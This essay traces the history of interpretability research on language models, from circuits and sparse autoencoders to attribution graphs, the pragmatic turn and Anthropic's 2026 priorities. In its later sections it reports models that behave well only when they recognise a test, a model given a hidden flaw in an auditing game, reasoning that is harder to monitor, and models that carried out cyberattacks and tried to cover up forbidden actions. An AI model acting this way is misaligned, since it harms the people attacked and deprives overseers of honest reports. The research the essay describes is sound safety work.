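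An advantage of transformer language models is that their inputs and outputs are text. In the one-layer model, every product of weights is a table relating tokens to tokens, which anyone who reads the language can check. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table would have 2.5 billion entries.

Anthropic's researchers kept much of the 2020 programme. They treated features as directions, traced the circuits that connect them, and preferred studying one mechanism closely to measuring performance on a benchmark. Some articles in their series, the Transformer Circuits Thread, include comments and replications from other researchers, as Distill's did.

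### Millions of features

The plan to work up from small models soon ran into difficulty with the MLP layers. According to Amodei, the team found some neurons that stood for clear words or concepts, but the vast majority were an incoherent mixture. Amodei tells this as though the team discovered and named superposition only after moving to language. *Zoom In* had already used the word in 2020, but the problem was more common in language models. In a 2023 note on the Elhage paper, Olah wrote that the team was "relieved" when other researchers also reported that typical neurons in language models respond to unrelated things.

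After the 2022 toy model had shown how a network could store features this way, Anthropic turned to sparse autoencoders to extract them. *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) trained an autoencoder with 4,096 features on the activity of the only MLP layer in a small transformer, which had 512 neurons. The researchers then replaced the layer's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how well the model still predicted text. On a scale where removing the layer scores 0% and leaving it intact scores 100%, the reconstruction scored 79%. The InceptionV1 project never had a measure of this kind. Much work remained, because the reconstruction lost roughly a fifth of the layer's usefulness even in about the simplest model that had such a layer.

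A year later the company tried a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Amodei writes that it found more than 30 million features, but *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) is more cautious. The largest autoencoder had 34 million features, about 65% of which never fired in a sample of ten million tokens, leaving roughly 12 million. Even these were incomplete, since Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London but Anthropic's researchers found features for only about 60% of them.

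Amodei believes that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. If so, 30 million features would be at most 3% of them, and 12 million about 1%. But nobody has counted the concepts, and as with InceptionV1's curves, the total depends on what counts as one feature.

Labelling 30 million features by hand, at five minutes each, would have taken one person about 1,250 working years, so Anthropic had AI models describe them. Olah had been reluctant to rely on this kind of automation in 2021.

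Once researchers had found a feature, they could raise or lower its activity and see what changed. In the best-known case, Anthropic increased the activity of a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge until the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. This is good evidence that the feature affects what the model writes, but weaker evidence about its ordinary role, because the researchers had raised its activity far above the usual level.

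### Explaining one prompt at a time

In 2025 Anthropic returned from studying features to studying circuits. Its researchers built attribution graphs, which show how features influence one another as a model responds to a particular prompt. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activates a feature for Texas. That feature, together with one for capitals, leads to "Austin". Amodei also mentions a model that plans ahead for rhymes when it writes poetry.

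To build such a graph, the researchers replace the MLP neurons with a larger set of learned features. The features never reproduce a layer's output $m$ perfectly, so the graph also needs an error term:

$$m = \sum_i f_i d_i + e$$

Here $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, $d_i$ is its direction, and $e$ is the error, meaning whatever the features miss. Suppose a layer adds 10 to the score for "Austin", and the features account for 7 of that. The graph shows the other 3 as coming from the error. The graph matches the model exactly on that prompt only because it includes this unexplained part. It also takes the attention patterns as given, so it doesn't show why a head attended to one word and not another.

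The errors add up when researchers leave them out. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Anthropic's researchers ran a small 18-layer model on the learned features alone, and it chose the same next token as the original model about half the time. In the companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), they estimated that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried on a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and said that even the successful cases captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

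I would not read that quarter as a quarter of the model.

Each graph covers a single prompt that the researchers chose. An attribution graph is therefore closer to the explanations of single decisions that the InceptionV1 project had set out to go beyond, although its features can recur in other prompts. Amodei acknowledged that people had found only a small number of circuits, largely by hand, and he expected a model to contain millions.

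Even so, he thought interpretability was on the verge of a breakthrough, and wanted it to detect most problems in models reliably by 2027. He compared the goal to a medical scan. This was a more modest aim than turning a network into readable code, because a doctor can find a tumour without understanding the whole body. Anthropic had also tried something close to the "auditing game" of 2019. One team gave a model a hidden flaw and several others looked for it. More than one found it, and some of those made good use of interpretability tools.

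### Useful or true

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had also invested heavily in sparse autoencoders. In March 2025 it reported disappointing results and gave the method lower priority. In one test, the task was to detect harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations, did better than classifiers built from autoencoder features, including on kinds of request absent from the training data. One might have expected the features to help most with these unfamiliar requests if they were the model's real units.

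In December 2025 the team's leader, Neel Nanda, and seven colleagues went further, announcing in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had turned away from ambitious reverse engineering over the past year. They would instead choose problems that matter for making advanced AI go well and that suit their skills, and measure progress on tasks that stand in for the real problem. They urged other researchers who shared their goals to do the same, and accepted that much of the resulting work would not count as mechanistic interpretability.

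Nanda had been a lead author on the 2021 paper on tiny transformers, so he knew the ambitious programme well when he changed his mind. His talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, began with an example from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misbehaviour, the model often recognised that it was being tested, so its good behaviour was hard to trust. Jack Lindsey's team weakened the model's internal representation of being in a test and ran the tests again, and the model sometimes behaved worse. The researchers needed a direction in the model's activations, an idea that goes back to *Zoom In*, but not a list of its other features or an account of its weights.

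The dispute is partly about what counts as success. The Circuits team had cared more about whether its claims were true than whether they were useful, and Olah told 80,000 Hours that researchers who reduced a network to a single number would lose sight of almost everything important in it. Nanda's team had come to worry more that researchers would spend years on explanations that look convincing without ever finding out whether they help with anything. The probe result illustrates what a practical test can reveal, but it doesn't settle whether full understanding is possible, since a tool can fail at one job because it is a poor tool.

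Leo Gao of OpenAI made the opposing case in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), published the same week. Gao compared full understanding to a debugger, which lets a programmer see what a program is doing instead of guessing from its output. Such understanding matters most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, such as when a model could be either well behaved or only pretending to be. Gao also thought the field was making measurable progress towards smaller and more faithful circuits.

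Gao's evidence included OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers. After training these small language models, Gao and colleagues deleted everything a model did not need for a given task. One task was to close quoted text in a computer program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit they found, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. This circuit is about as easy to follow as a good diagram of the curve circuit.

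On average, circuits in these sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. But the tasks were simple, and sparse models take far more computing power to train. The researchers also had trouble scaling them beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping them interpretable. Studying sparse models may help people understand how ordinary ones work, but it doesn't explain any particular model already in use.

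Many researchers kept working on reverse engineering after the pragmatic turn. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, part of a 2025 survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people worked on it full-time. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* gives 30 to 60 for pragmatic interpretability. The boundary between the two is unclear, and at least one researcher, Lee Sharkey, is listed under both. Even the lower figure for reverse engineering is about ten times the number of researchers working on circuits in 2020.

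### Anthropic changes its priorities

Anthropic's own team made a similar change. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the team had historically focused mainly on a long-term effort to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the previous year, it had shifted substantially towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

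Lindsey's reasons concern the models more than any failure of the earlier research. Developers have relied on reading what a model writes as it reasons, but newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers may therefore have to look at the activations to catch problems.

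Models had also begun to misbehave in ways that called for investigation. Lindsey mentions cyberattacks on real people and systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. After such an incident, investigators want to know what the model was representing when it acted and what in its situation led to the decision. Lindsey presents answering these questions about a single event as urgent work, whereas in 2021 Olah had treated such partial help as a fallback if full understanding proved too hard.

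The tools have changed to match. Sparse autoencoders are still in use, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) for June included a new variant, but the October edition was about the Jacobian lens, which reads out concepts from a model's middle layers. The lens starts from the Jacobian, a table of how much a slight change in each number in a middle layer would change each later number, and averages this table over many positions in many texts. On the question about Dallas, a good readout might show "Texas" before the model answers "Austin". Some positions give very noisy tables, so Kola Ayonrinde and Lindsey sorted the activations into clusters and learned how much weight to give each one, which in practice mostly meant discarding the bad clusters. The improved lens was better at revealing the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, and it doesn't require first dividing the model into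 all its features.
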